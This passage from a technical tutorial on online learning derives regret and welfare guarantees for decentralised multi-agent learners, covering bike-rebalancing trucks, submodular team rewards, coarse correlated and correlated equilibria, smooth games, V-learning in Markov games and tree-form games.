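With β = 3, Δ = 1 and both slopes equal to 1, this factor is 6 for a single node, 48 for a path with one arrow and 384 for a path with two. For linear and squared exponential kernels, the regret bound is sublinear at any fixed depth because the information gain grows only as a power of ln T. If the information gain grows like Tᶜ, as it can for Matérn kernels, the bound is sublinear only when c < 1/(N + 2). The bike graph avoids most of this growth because its last step is a known sum.

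### One learner for each decision

D-CBO-MW gives each of the m learners its own K weights, and all of them use the same models. A round goes as follows:

1. Every learner draws an action from its own mixed strategy, without seeing the others' draws.
2. The team observes the outside influences and the value at every node.
3. For each learner and each of its actions, the models give an optimistic total reward, with the other learners' actual actions and the outside influences held fixed.
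4. Each learner multiplies the weight of each action by exp(η × its optimistic reward).
5. The team adds the round's data to the models.

Five trucks now need 580 weights in total instead of 21 billion. For each truck, the other four act as an adaptive adversary, but they cannot react to its current draw, so the usual regret bound applies.

As with GP-MW, the optimistic rewards in step 3 must be computed from earlier data and clipped to [0,1]. The printed pseudocode for D-SubUCB, the 2021 algorithm of Sessa and colleagues, updates the models with the current outcome before computing the rewards, so the standard regret bound does not directly apply. Computing the rewards with the previous round's models fixes this.

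### How a team can get stuck

Low regret for every learner does not guarantee the best joint action. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) contains a two-player example that also works as a team problem. Suppose truck A can visit depot 1 or depot 2, while truck B can visit depot 1 or stay at home. Each depot visited earns the team 1, and a second visit to the same depot adds nothing. If A always visits depot 1 and B always stays at home, the team earns 1. Neither truck can increase this by changing its own action alone, so both have zero regret. But the team would earn 2 if A visited depot 2 and B visited depot 1.

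Multiplicative weights with equal starting weights would escape this trap. Depot 2 is never worse for A and is better whenever B visits depot 1, so A gradually moves there. The example still limits what can be proved from low regret alone.

Without further assumptions, the loss can be much worse. If the team earns 1 only when both trucks go to depot 2, and both always go to depot 1, neither has any regret and the team earns nothing. The guarantee for D-CBO-MW therefore assumes that the reward is monotone, meaning that adding resources never reduces it, and submodular, meaning that an addition is worth less when more is already in place. An extra bike at an empty depot usually produces more trips than an extra bike at a full one. For quantities that vary continuously, the condition is called DR-submodularity, and it requires

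r(x + ke) − r(x) ≥ r(y + ke) − r(y)

whenever x ≤ y in every coordinate, where e is one coordinate direction and k ≥ 0.

Finding the best joint action is NP-hard in general even under these assumptions, so an efficient method can be expected to reach only a fraction of the best reward. When an algorithm can query the value of any allocation, greedy selection reaches ½ of the best welfare and a more elaborate method reaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. *Multi-Agent Combinatorial-Multi-Armed-Bandit framework for the Submodular Welfare Problem*, by Pokhriyal, Jain and Aggarwal, studies the harder case where only aggregate outcomes are visible. Sessa and colleagues point out that an earlier bandit method also reaches 63%, but with an error of order T^(8/9). They assume smooth rewards so that the team can learn faster.

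### The guarantee, line by line

Let xₜ be the joint action played in round t, and let rₜ(x) be the expected reward of joint action x under that round's outside influences. Let xₜ[i→a] be xₜ with learner i's action replaced by a. The best fixed joint action is x*, with components x*ᵢ. Its total reward is OPT = Σₜ rₜ(x*). Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and doing nothing gives a reward of 0.

Let Uₜ be the optimistic reward and Cₜ the model error. On the confidence event, Uₜ is at least rₜ for every joint action, and Uₜ(xₜ) is at most rₜ(xₜ) + Cₜ. Let Rᵢ be learner i's realised regret measured with the optimistic rewards. Since x*ᵢ is one of learner i's fixed actions,

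Σₜ Uₜ(xₜ[i→x*ᵢ]) − Σₜ Uₜ(xₜ) ≤ Rᵢ.

The confidence event turns this into a statement about true rewards:

Σₜ rₜ(xₜ[i→x*ᵢ]) − Σₜ rₜ(xₜ) ≤ Rᵢ + Σₜ Cₜ.

Adding up the m learners gives

Σₜ Σᵢ [rₜ(xₜ[i→x*ᵢ]) − rₜ(xₜ)] ≤ Σᵢ Rᵢ + m Σₜ Cₜ.

It remains to compare the left side with OPT. In each round, submodularity and monotonicity imply

Σᵢ [rₜ(xₜ[i→x*ᵢ]) − rₜ(xₜ)] ≥ rₜ(x*) − 2rₜ(xₜ).

To see this for the trucks, we can split each replacement into two steps, first removing truck i and then adding a truck that follows x*ᵢ. We can compare the second steps with a process in which a second fleet following x* joins the full first fleet one truck at a time. By submodularity, each new truck adds no more reward to this growing fleet than it would to the first fleet without truck i. The gains from the second steps therefore total at least the reward of both fleets together minus rₜ(xₜ), which is at least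 rₜ(x*) − rₜ(xₜ).

To bound the losses from removals, we can build up the first fleet one truck at a time. Each truck adds at least as much when it arrives as the team would lose by removing it from the complete fleet. The gains on arrival sum to rₜ(xₜ), so the losses from the separate removals sum to at most rₜ(xₜ). Subtracting these losses from the gains proves the inequality.

Summing over rounds and rearranging yields

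Σₜ rₜ(xₜ) ≥ ½ OPT − ½(m Σₜ Cₜ + Σᵢ Rᵢ).

Sussex and colleagues state the result in the form

Σₜ rₜ(xₜ) ≥ α OPT − m Σₜ Cₜ − Σᵢ Rᵢ,

where α is at least ½. This form does not multiply the error terms by α, so it is weaker when they are positive.

The model error appears m times because every learner's comparison contains the same overestimate of the reward at xₜ. Sessa and colleagues avoid this by rewarding each truck with an equal share of the optimistic trip count in the region it serves. These shares add up to the total reward of the served regions, so the model error appears only once. This variant requires interchangeable trucks and has an extra error term, which vanishes when each truck serves only one region.

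The choice of rewards for the learners can also improve α. For resource allocation games whose welfare functions are concave and have curvature at most c, *Tractable mechanisms for computing near-optimal utility functions* (2021) gives a reward rule that guarantees equilibrium welfare of at least 1 − c/e times the best possible. With c = 1, the guarantee is about 63% instead of 50%.

### Curvature and the value of α

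Curvature measures how quickly returns diminish. It compares the value of a small addition to a very full system with its value in an empty one. In terms of marginal rewards, the worst-case curvature is

c = 1 − the smallest ratio (marginal reward at 2x_max)/(marginal reward at 0),

where the minimum is over rounds and coordinates, and x_max sets every coordinate to its largest value. The factor 2 leaves room for both fleets in the proof. A linear reward has c = 0, and c = 1 means that some addition eventually becomes worthless.

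If the reward has curvature c, adding the first fleet to the second increases the reward by at least (1 − c)rₜ(xₜ). The reward of both fleets together is therefore at least rₜ(x*) + (1 − c)rₜ(xₜ). This replaces the 2 in the inequality with 1 + c, so α = 1/(1 + c), which is ⅔ when c = ½. *Bounding Inefficiency of Equilibria in Continuous Actions Games using Submodularity and Curvature* (Sessa, Kamgarpour and Krause, 2019) proves the corresponding factor of 1 + c for equilibria of games with continuous actions.

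A single unusual round can make the worst-case curvature large. The theorem therefore also holds with α = 1 − c_avg, where c_avg is computed by adding up the marginal rewards over all rounds before taking the ratio. This works because x* is the same in every round, so the total reward gained by adding x*ᵢ to the other learners' actions is at least 1 − c_avg times the total reward x*ᵢ would earn alone. If 199 similar days have curvature 0.1 and one has curvature 1, this gives α ≈ 0.90 instead of ½.

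In the bike problem, both curvatures are probably close to 1. Their definition uses the reward with 16 bikes per truck at every location, or 80 bikes at each. Average demand in the 2019 trip records that Sessa and colleagues used was only about nine trips per location per day, so an extra bike at a quiet location would add almost nothing to the reward. With curvatures close to 1, the formula 1/(1 + c) gives an α of about ½, while 1 − c_avg gives almost 0, which is too small to be useful.

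### The budget of failure probability

The derivation uses one confidence event and m regret bounds. Sussex and colleagues allow the confidence event to fail with probability δ/2 and each learner's regret bound to fail with probability δ/(2m). By the union bound, the confidence event and all m regret bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ.

The confidence event requires a union bound over the models. The paper's general setting has m models, one for each node, so each model gets a failure probability of δ/(2m). The bike problem has different numbers of models and learners, and with δ = 0.05 the failure probability is divided as follows.

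| Statement | Number | Failure probability of each | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A region's true trip function stays within its error band | 15 | 0.00167 | 0.025 |
| A truck's realised regret stays within its bound | 5 | 0.005 | 0.025 |

Having 15 models instead of one widens the bands only slightly. With B = 1, an information gain of 19, and noise in the same units as before, β rises from 7.75 to 8.14, or 5%.

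All the learners can share one confidence event because it covers the reward of every joint action in every round. Each learner's optimistic rewards come from the same function Uₜ, with only that learner's part of the joint action varying. Adding trucks therefore adds regret bounds to the list but no new confidence statements, as long as the models stay the same. If each truck fitted models only to its own measurements, the list would need 75 confidence statements instead of 15.

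The regret bounds do need separate treatment, because each learner makes its own random draws. With probability at least 1 − δ/(2m), learner i satisfies

Rᵢ ≤ √(T ln K / 2) + √(T ln(2m/δ) / 2).

The final guarantee contains only the sum of the regrets, however, so a direct bound on the team's summed luck can replace these m statements. As in the parity game, this removes the m from the logarithm and leaves ln(2/δ). The 2021 bound of Sessa and colleagues already has this smaller logarithm, which the direct bound justifies but separate bounds for the learners would not.

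### Five trucks over 200 days

For T = 200, K = 116, m = 5 and δ = 0.05, each truck's regret bound is 21.8 + 23.0 = 44.8, and the five bounds sum to 224. The reward is at most 1 per day, so OPT is at most 200. The guaranteed lower bound on the reward is therefore negative even with α = 1 and perfect models, which gives no information because the reward is never negative.

Halving the error terms along with OPT does not help at this horizon, because OPT − 224 is still negative. The direct bound on luck lowers 224 to 205, which is still greater than OPT.

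If we ignore model error, the published guarantee becomes positive once α OPT exceeds 15.85√T. The table shows how many days this takes for α = ½ and the effect of the two improvements.

| Best fixed allocation's reward per day | Published form | Error terms halved | Halved, with one bound on total luck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,005 | 252 | 211 |
| 0.5 | 4,018 | 1,005 | 841 |
| 0.2 | 25,112 | 6,278 | 5,256 |

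A single learner choosing among all 21 billion combinations would have a regret bound of 68 over 200 days, and its guarantee would become positive after 24 days if the best allocation earned 1 per day. The main term of its bound is √(Tm ln K / 2), while the main terms for the five separate learners add up to m√(T ln K / 2). Splitting the problem makes it computable but multiplies the main term by √m, in addition to the loss from α.

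Model error lengthens these horizons. In the earlier GP-MW example, where the reward is linear in three features, model error adds 4,455 to the regret bound over 10,000 rounds. With five learners, this grows to about 22,300, which is more than the team could earn in those rounds. Even if the best joint action earned 1 in every round, the guarantee would become positive only after about 72,000 rounds.

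### Eight networks with an adversary

Sussex and colleagues tested the single-learner algorithm on eight small causal networks, made by adding an adversary to each of four standard test functions in two ways. In the "Penny" versions, the adversary controls a factor that multiplies a key value, much as in matching pennies. In the "Perturb" versions, it shifts some of the learner's actions. The adversary played randomly in 20% of rounds and otherwise tried to minimise the reward, knowing the learner's strategy and the network.

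Over 100 rounds and ten repeats, CBO-MW had the lowest or joint-lowest regret in seven of the eight networks. Regret generally grew linearly for GP-UCB and for MCBO, which uses the causal graph but ignores adversaries. GP-MW's regret grew sublinearly, but usually faster than CBO-MW's.

The largest improvements came in the Alpine networks, where the nodes form a chain and each depends on only a few inputs. GP-MW did better in Ackley-Penny, where both intermediate nodes depend on all four of the learner's actions. Separate models help little there, as the theory predicts. The experimenters tuned each method's settings with a small preliminary search and used fresh random seeds for the reported runs.

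### The Louisville bike simulator

Both research teams used trip records from Louisville, Kentucky, as demand in a simulator with 40 vehicles and five trucks. Sessa and colleagues simulated the year 2019, with 134 possible drop-off locations. Their learners saw the day's weather and total demand only after placing the vehicles.

| Strategy | Trips completed | Share of demand met |
| --- | --- | --- |
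| Random placement once a week, no rebalancing | 106,594 | 26% |
| Random locations every night | 129,281 | 31% |
| D-SubUCB with equal shares | 281,642 | 67% |

D-SubUCB learned within a few days to put vehicles near the busiest areas. The equal-share version did better than the version in which every truck receives the total reward, in line with its smaller model-error term. A team of Exp3 learners, which used no model of demand, explored for much longer and completed fewer trips.

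The absolute numbers are optimistic, since each vehicle made about 20 trips a day. The simulator moved a vehicle to its destination immediately, so the next user didn't have to wait for it to arrive. The researchers also set the models' parameters beforehand using 100 random data points.

The 2024 version of the simulator in Sussex and colleagues takes a bike out of service for 30 minutes per trip. It has 116 depots, and a user takes a bike only if one is available within 0.8 kilometres. D-CBO-MW used one model for each of the 15 regions, while a distributed version of GP-MW used a single model for total trips. Both started with ten days of random placement. More trips in any region always raise the total, so the optimistic reward here uses the top of each region's confidence band and needs no neural-network search.

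Over 200 weekdays and ten repeats, D-CBO-MW led to more completed trips than distributed GP-MW or random placement. Most of its advantage over GP-MW came early, when its smaller regional models learned demand faster. The comparison supports using the graph, but it doesn't measure α, because Sussex and colleagues did not compute the best fixed allocation.

Average daily trips, scaled so the maximum possible reward is 1, stayed at or below about 0.2. The team's total reward over 200 days was therefore at most about 40, while the theorem allows a combined regret of 224 before counting model error. If the best fixed allocation also earned 0.2 per day, the published guarantee would become positive only after about 96 years of weekdays. Scaling the rewards to a tighter range would shorten that time, provided no single day could exceed the new maximum.

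The trucks could do well so much sooner because Louisville's demand was not adversarial. Busy areas tended to stay busy, and the regional models carried information from one depot to another. The regret bound, however, also has to hold when rewards change unpredictably every day.

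## Self-interested learners: equilibrium and welfare guarantees

The five trucks shared one reward, but in most games each player has its own losses, so there is no common total to compare with the best joint action. Low regret still brings the players' joint behaviour close to an equilibrium. In some games it also limits how much the players lose in total by acting selfishly.

### From small regret to a coarse correlated equilibrium

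Let σ be the record of play, meaning the distribution that gives probability 1/T to the joint action of each round. Write ℓᵢ(s) for player i's loss under the joint action s, and ℓᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ) for its loss if it plays a while the others keep to s. The record is an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium if, for every player i and every action a,

E_σ[ℓᵢ(s)] ≤ E_σ[ℓᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ)] + ε.

The left side is the player's actual total loss divided by T. The expected value on the right is the total loss of always playing a against the others' actual moves, also divided by T. The inequality therefore holds for all a exactly when player i's realised regret is at most εT, so the record is an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium if and only if every player's realised regret is at most εT. This is true whatever rules the players use, and whether or not they know they are in a game.

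All n regrets have to be small in the same run, which calls for the union bound. If each player runs multiplicative weights with K actions and gets a failure probability of δ/n, the record is an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium with probability at least 1 − δ once

T ≥ (√(ln K) + √(ln(n/δ)))² / (2ε²).

For K = 10, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this gives the earlier figures of about 3,400 rounds with 10 players and 4,800 rounds with 1,000 players. Ten players with ten actions each have 10 billion joint actions, and the record contains at most 3,400 of them. If the players see only their own payoffs and run Exp3-IX, 10 players need about 196,000 rounds for the same guarantee.

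### Zero-sum games and the minmax theorem

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's loss is the other's gain. Let ℓ(a, b) be the row player's loss, which the column player tries to make large. Let p̄ and q̄ be the frequencies with which the two players chose their actions, and v the row player's average loss over the game. If both realised regrets are at most εT, then

v ≤ minₐ ℓ(a, q̄) + ε and v ≥ max_b ℓ(p̄, b) − ε.

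Together these give

max_b ℓ(p̄, b) ≤ minₐ ℓ(a, q̄) + 2ε.

When the players independently use p̄ and q̄, the loss lies between minₐ ℓ(a, q̄) and max_b ℓ(p̄, b), so neither player can gain more than 2ε by switching strategies alone. The pair is therefore a 2ε-Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of independent strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone.

The same inequality proves von Neumann's minmax theorem. The left side is at least min_p max_b ℓ(p, b), and the right side is at most max_q minₐ ℓ(a, q) + 2ε. Since no-regret rules exist, ε can be arbitrarily small, so the minmax value is at most the maxmin value. The opposite inequality holds because moving second is never a disadvantage. Freund and Schapire proved the theorem this way from a regret bound, and *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999) also presents the method as a way to solve a game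 approximately.

A computer that knows the game can run multiplicative weights for both players without random draws, by giving each player its expected losses against the other's current mixed strategy. The regret bounds then hold with certainty. If each player has 10 actions, 461 rounds are enough for the average strategies to form a 0.1-Nash equilibrium. With random draws, reaching the same accuracy with 99% probability takes about 2,900 rounds. Both guarantees apply only to strategies averaged over all rounds, so the strategies in the last round may be far from equilibrium.

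### What a coarse correlated equilibrium allows

In games that have more than two players or are not zero-sum, the frequencies of each player's actions need not form an equilibrium, because the record of joint play may contain correlations that disappear when the players act independently. The record itself can also look unreasonable.

Suppose two friends each choose between café A, café B and staying at home. Meeting at a café is worth 1 to each, sitting in a café alone 0.1, and staying at home 0. In the record, they both went to A a third of the time, both went to B a third of the time, and both stayed at home the rest of the time. Each earned ⅔ on average. Always going to A would have earned ⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × 0.1 = 0.4, always going to B the same, and always staying at home 0. Neither has any regret, so the record is an exact coarse correlated equilibrium, even though both friends sometimes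 stayed at home, which is worse than going to either café whatever the other person does.

Two friends who ran multiplicative weights would soon stop staying at home, since that option falls at least 0.1 further behind every round. But low external regret alone does not rule out staying at home, as with the two trucks that got stuck.

### Swap regret and correlated equilibrium

The friends would have done better with the rule "whenever I was going to stay at home, go to A instead". External regret ignores such rules because it compares the learner only with fixed actions. Swap regret allows every map φ from actions to actions:

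max_φ Σₜ [ℓₜ(aₜ) − ℓₜ(φ(aₜ))].

In the café example, it is 0.1 × ⅓ ≈ 0.033 per round. Swap regret is at least as large as external regret, because external regret is the special case in which the map sends every action to the same one.

If every player's swap regret is at most εT, the record is an ε-correlated equilibrium. This means that if a mediator draws a joint action from the record and tells each player only its own part, no player can gain more than ε on average by using any rule φ to replace its recommended action. The proof is the same as before, with φ(aₜ) in place of the fixed action.

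Blum and Mansour found a way to build a learner with low swap regret from K learners with low external regret, one for each action. In each round, learner a proposes a mixed strategy q(·|a). The player then uses a mixed strategy p that satisfies

p(b) = Σₐ p(a) q(b|a) for every b.

Drawing an action from p is therefore the same as drawing a learner from p and following its proposal. Learner a then receives the scaled loss vector p(a)ℓₜ, so the player's total expected loss is the sum of the K learners' losses. For any φ, learner a does nearly as well as always choosing φ(a), so the player's swap regret is at most the sum of the learners' external regrets.

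With multiplicative weights, learner a's losses in a round lie in an interval of length pₜ(a), so Hoeffding's lemma gives a term of ηpₜ(a)²/8. These terms add up to at most η/8 per round over all the learners, and the total is at most (K ln K)/η + ηT/8. The best η gives

expected-play swap regret ≤ √(TK ln K / 2),

which is √K times the bound for external regret.

Going from expected to actual play also costs more. For external regret, the learner's luck was the same in every comparison and needed a single bound. Here the comparison action φ(aₜ) depends on the draw, so the luck is different for each map. There are Kᴷ maps, and a union over them and over n players adds

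√(2T(K ln K + ln(n/δ)))

to each player's bound. For K = 10, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, a correlated equilibrium takes about 50,000 rounds with 10 players and 55,000 with 1,000 players. The number of players matters even less than before, because K ln K is already 23.

### Smooth games

An equilibrium can be bad for everyone, so a welfare guarantee needs some property of the game itself. Let C(s) be the sum of all players' losses under the joint action s. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for any two joint actions s and s*,

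Σᵢ ℓᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λC(s*) + μC(s).

The left side is the sum of the costs each player would incur by switching alone to its part of s*. If s* is much better than s, the inequality implies that some player would gain from such a switch. The guarantee for the trucks used a similar inequality for a shared reward.

Route choice is a standard example. Suppose the delay on each road equals the number of drivers on it. If x drivers use a road under s and y use it under s*, each of the y pays at most x + 1 on that road when switching alone. For whole numbers,

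y(x + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)x².

When y = 1, the difference between the two sides is (x − 1)(x − 2)/3, which is never negative for a whole number x. A road with x drivers has a total cost of x², so summing the inequality over all roads shows that the game is (5/3, 1/3)-smooth.

Now let s* be the best joint action, and Rᵢ player i's realised regret. Each player's total loss is at most that of always playing s*ᵢ, plus Rᵢ. Adding up the players, applying smoothness in every round and moving the term with μ to the left gives

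average total loss ≤ λ/(1 − μ) × C(s*) + (R₁ + … + Rₙ)/((1 − μ)T).

Smoothness bounds the price of anarchy by the factor λ/(1 − μ). For the drivers this bound is 2.5, so if they use no-regret learning, their total delay is at most 2.5 times the minimum, plus an error that vanishes like 1/√T.

### A faster rate for a slightly worse factor

Foster and colleagues make the error shrink like 1/T by accepting a slightly larger factor. Their condition, low approximate regret, requires that for every action a

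(1 − ε) Σₜ pₜ·ℓₜ ≤ Σₜ ℓₜ(a) + A/ε,

where ε is now a small fraction of extra loss and A hardly grows with T. Multiplicative weights satisfies this with A = ln K, as we can see by multiplying the small-loss bound by 1 − ε.

The step to actual losses uses a version of Freedman's inequality. As before, the total variance of a player's luck is at most its total average loss, V = Σₜ pₜ·ℓₜ. V is random, and covering log₂ T possible ranges for it puts log₂ T inside the logarithm. With probability at least 1 − δ, the luck is at most

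4√(V ln(log₂ T/δ)) + 2 ln(log₂ T/δ).

The square root would normally bring back the slow rate. But 4√(VL) ≤ εV + 4L/ε for any L, and the term εV is again a small percentage of the player's loss, which low approximate regret controls. With γ = 2ε/(1 + ε), the result for one player is

(1 − γ) Σₜ ℓₜ(aₜ) ≤ minₐ Σₜ ℓₜ(a) + [4A + 12 ln(log₂ T/δ)]/γ.

Each of the n players gets a failure probability of δ/n, and the union bound makes all n inequalities hold at once. The smoothness argument then works as before. This gives the proposition of Foster and colleagues: in a (λ, μ)-smooth game whose players all have low approximate regret, with probability at least 1 − δ,

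average total loss ≤ λ/(1 − μ − γ) × C(s*) + (n/T) × [4A + 12 ln(n log₂ T/δ)] / (γ(1 − μ − γ)).

The faster rate is in effect a small-loss bound for the whole group, and it helps mainly when the optimal loss is close to zero. For 10 drivers with 10 routes each, losses scaled to [0,1], 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, ordinary regret bounds give a factor of 2.5 and an error of 0.44. With γ = 0.1, the proposition gives a factor of 2.94 and an error of 2.17, out of a maximum total loss of 10 per round. A longer game reduces the error but not the factor. Even with the best choice of γ, the proposition's bound is smaller than the ordinary one only if the optimal loss is below about 0.007 per driver per round. The large constant 12 comes from the high-probability step, and the corresponding bound on expected loss has an error term of only (n/T) × A/(ε(1 − μ − ε)).

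Under bandit feedback, Exp3 does not seem to have low approximate regret. Foster and colleagues therefore replace the entropy penalty with a sum of logarithms, −Σₐ ln p(a), which gives A of order K ln T. This version bounds only the expected loss.

They also allow players to leave and newcomers with different losses to replace them. The best joint action then changes over time, and a learner may have to return to an action whose weight has almost vanished. Mixing in a little uniform play keeps every probability at or above 1/(KT), and A becomes 2 ln(KT). In first-price auctions for several items, where each bidder wants one item, the average welfare is then at least 1/3.16 of the optimum, up to a factor of 1 + ε, provided that each bidder's chance of being replaced in a round is at most

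ε²v/(ln(KT) ln(1/v)),

where v is the lowest value that any bidder puts on an item. With ε = v = 0.1, 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, this allows about one replacement per bidder every 26,500 rounds, which is longer than the game.

### Games with states

In a Markov game, the players' actions also affect the state they face next. The game consists of episodes of H steps. At each step, all players see the current state, choose actions simultaneously and receive rewards between 0 and 1. The next state is random, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the joint action. Let S be the number of states, K the largest number of actions that any player has, and T now the number of episodes.

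With ten players and ten actions each, a player would need 10 billion numbers per state and step to store a value for every joint action. *V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) avoids this table. Each player estimates only the value of each state, which is the total reward it can expect from there to the end of the episode, and uses a separate bandit learner for every state and step to choose its actions. For each state and step, the player stores one value estimate and one weight for each of its own actions.

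Mao, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *On Improving Model-Free Algorithms for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give a version that works directly with Exp3-IX. When the players reach state s at step h, each of them does the following:

1. It draws an action from its bandit learner for (s, h) and observes its own reward r and the next state s′.
2. It adds r to its current estimate of the value of s′, subtracts the sum from the largest possible total, and divides by H. The result is the loss that it gives to the bandit learner.
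3. At the end of a stage, which is a block of visits to (s, h), it sets the estimated value of s to the stage's average of r plus the value of s′, plus a bonus. It caps the estimate at H − h + 1 and restarts the bandit learner.

The losses in step 2 are hard to predict because the other players are learning and the values of later states keep changing. Exp3-IX still works because its regret bound holds against an adaptive adversary. After a stage of m visits, the bonus is 6√(H²Kι/m), where ι is a logarithmic factor from the union bound. The bonus covers the bandit learner's regret and the randomness of the next states, so the estimates stay optimistic.

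For a given state and step, each stage is about 1 + 1/H times as long as the one before. An error at one step carries over to the previous step, multiplied by at most 1 + 1/H. Over H steps, errors therefore grow by a factor of at most (1 + 1/H)ᴴ, which is less than e ≈ 2.72. If the stages doubled in length, this factor could be up to 2ᴴ, or 32 for H = 5. The original version by Jin and colleagues gives recent visits more weight instead of using stages, so it requires bandit learners with a weighted regret guarantee.

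### Turning the record into a policy

In a one-shot game, the record of play is itself the equilibrium. With states, a player who deviates at the first step may lead everyone to states that the record hardly covers, and Jin and colleagues point out that no computationally efficient no-regret algorithm exists for Markov games. Their players therefore assemble a policy from the mixed strategies they used while learning. In the version with stages, a random seed known to all players selects the parts:

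1. The seed picks an episode k at random.
2. In the current state, the players look up the last stage completed there before episode k. The seed picks one visit from that stage, which took place in some episode j.
3. Each player independently draws an action from the mixed strategy it used on that visit.
4. The players move to the next state and repeat from step 2 with j in place of k.

This procedure reproduces the averages in the value estimates. By induction backwards from the last step, a player's optimistic value is at least what it could earn by deviating from this policy. Subtracting the bonuses instead of adding them gives a value that is at most what the policy earns. The possible gain from deviating is therefore at most the gap between the two values, and the gap grows by two bonuses at each step.

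Adding up the bonuses gives the number of episodes. After N visits to a state, the last complete stage contains about N/H of them, so the bonus is of order √(H³Kι/N). Over T episodes and S states, the bonuses at one step sum to at most order √(H³SKTι). There are H steps, which multiplies this by H. Dividing by T gives an average gap of order √(H⁵SKι/T), and setting this equal to ε gives

T of order H⁵SKι/ε².

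The players need the shared seed only when they use the final policy. While learning, they don't need to communicate or know that other players exist.

### Players, states, steps and stages in one union bound

The proof needs the bandit bound to hold for every player, state, step and stage in the same run. Mao and colleagues use

ι = ln(2nSKHT/δ).

A game with 10 players, 10 actions per player, 100 states and 5 steps takes about 450 million episodes when δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.5 (a tenth of the largest possible reward), even if the unknown constant in the bound is 1. Here ι is 36. With 1,000 players, ι rises by 4.6, plus a little for the longer game, so the number of episodes grows by about 13%. The T in the logarithm is larger than necessary, because a state has fewer than 100 stages in that many episodes. Using the number of stages instead would lower ι to about 21.

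An earlier centralised method that Jin and colleagues use for comparison needs on the order of H⁴S²/ε² episodes times the product of all players' action counts, which is 2.5 × 10¹⁷ in this example.

The table shows how the number of episodes depends on the kind of equilibrium, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Equilibrium | Players | Episodes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nash | Two, zero-sum | H⁵SK/ε² |
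| Coarse correlated | Any number | H⁵SK/ε² |
| Correlated | Any number | H⁵SK²/ε² |
| Nash | Any number | Exponential in the number of players |

Correlated equilibria need learners with low swap regret, which multiplies the regret by √K and therefore the number of episodes by K. The last row is a lower bound that already holds for one-step games with two actions per player and no noise, as Song, Mei and Bai (2022) explain in *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games*. A Nash equilibrium requires players' strategies to be independent, and dropping this requirement makes learning feasible for large groups.

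For coarse correlated equilibria, the dependence on K, S and ε is optimal up to logarithmic factors. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games* (2021) gives the reason for two players: if one has only a single action, the other faces an ordinary single-player learning problem, which takes at least order H³SK/ε² episodes. The upper bound is larger than this by a factor of H².

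### When players can see totals

In some Markov games, a player's reward depends on the others only through a total, such as overall electricity demand. Two papers from 2026 use this structure. In one, Huang, Mu and Chen's *Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games*, stages grow faster when the total fluctuates more. However, the rule rounds stage lengths down, so with H = 5 and small fluctuations, stages can stay at five visits indefinitely, and the bonus never shrinks. The bandit learner also uses the plain importance-weighted estimate, whose large variance caused the bad runs of Exp3.

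*Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games* (Mu, Chen and Jia, 2026) makes each stage at least one visit longer than the last and returns to implicit exploration. It also uses the total to improve the learner. A player who knows its own reward function can work out from the total what every action would have earned in the current step, but not which state another action would have led to. The learner therefore uses full information for the immediate reward and a bandit estimate for the rest of the episode. It also predicts the next immediate losses from their averages so far.

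With h steps left, the immediate reward accounts for at most 1/h of the loss, so the benefit is largest near the end of an episode. In the last step, the bandit part and the factor √K both disappear. Earlier, the worst-case bound for a stage of m visits is still 6h√(Kι/m), as in Mao and colleagues' version. For long stages, Mu and colleagues prove that their bound is lower than the pure bandit bound by at least (2√K − 3/√2)√(ι/m). With 10 actions and 5 steps left, this minimum reduction is about 4% of the worst-case bound. The number of episodes keeps the same order, H⁵SK/ε² for coarse correlated equilibria and H⁵SK²/ε² for correlated equilibria. If the total also allowed accurate predictions of future value, the factor √K would disappear from the stage bound.

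Mu and colleagues simulated ten households with solar panels and a shared battery over five periods a day. Each household chose to use 2, 3 or 4 kilowatt-hours per period, and the price rose with total demand. After 20,000 episodes of their algorithm, a household could gain an average of 0.332 over five runs by deviating from the current strategies, where the largest possible reward is 5. The possible gain was 0.364 with the algorithm of Mao and colleagues and 0.372 with a version of their own without the totals. A gain of 0.332 is about 3.3 yuan a day, and a household's average reward was 12.9 yuan. The policy assembled from the record reduced the possible gain to 0.138, or about 1.4 yuan.

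Even with a constant of 1, the theorem would require around 700 million episodes to guarantee a gap of 0.138 at δ = 0.01, so the learners did far better than their guarantee. Independent deep-learning agents earned more, 14.6 yuan, but a household could have gained 8.1 yuan by deviating from their strategies.

### Sequential games with unknown structure

V-learning assumes that the players know the set of states and that the rules for moving between them stay the same. *Model-Free Online Learning in Unknown Sequential Decision Making Problems and Games* (Farina and Sandholm, 2021) drops both assumptions for tree-form games such as poker. The player discovers each decision point only on reaching it, and the opponents may change their behaviour and the payoffs from one game to the next.

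Each decision point gets its own full-information learner when the player first reaches it. Low regret at every decision point implies low regret for the whole game, a principle known as counterfactual regret minimisation. The player sees only the payoff at the end of the path it took, so it divides this payoff by the probability that its own choices would follow that path and passes the result to the learners on that path.

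That probability must not be too small. If the player explored with probability 0.1 at each decision point separately, the chance of following a particular path through ten of them could be as low as 10⁻¹⁰. Farina and Sandholm instead have the player decide at random before the game either to explore throughout, with probability βₜ, or to follow its learners throughout. If the exploring player chooses each action with probability proportional to the number of endings it leads to, then in a game with 1,000 endings and βₜ = 0.1, every path has a probability of at least 10⁻⁴.

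Two concentration bounds connect the learners' regret to the player's. One covers the difference between actual play and what the learners recommended, and is of order √(T ln(1/δ)) plus the sum of the βₜ. The other covers the errors of the estimated payoffs, and is of order √(T ln(1/δ))/β_T. Each gets a failure probability of δ/2, and the union bound joins them. With βₜ proportional to t^(−1/4), both the cost of exploring and the estimation error are of order T^(3/4), and with probability at least 1 − δ,

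realised regret ≤ cT^(3/4) √(ln(2/δ)),

where c depends on the game and the range of payoffs. The bound covers every complete plan for the game at once. A union over all plans adds the logarithm of their number, which c can absorb.

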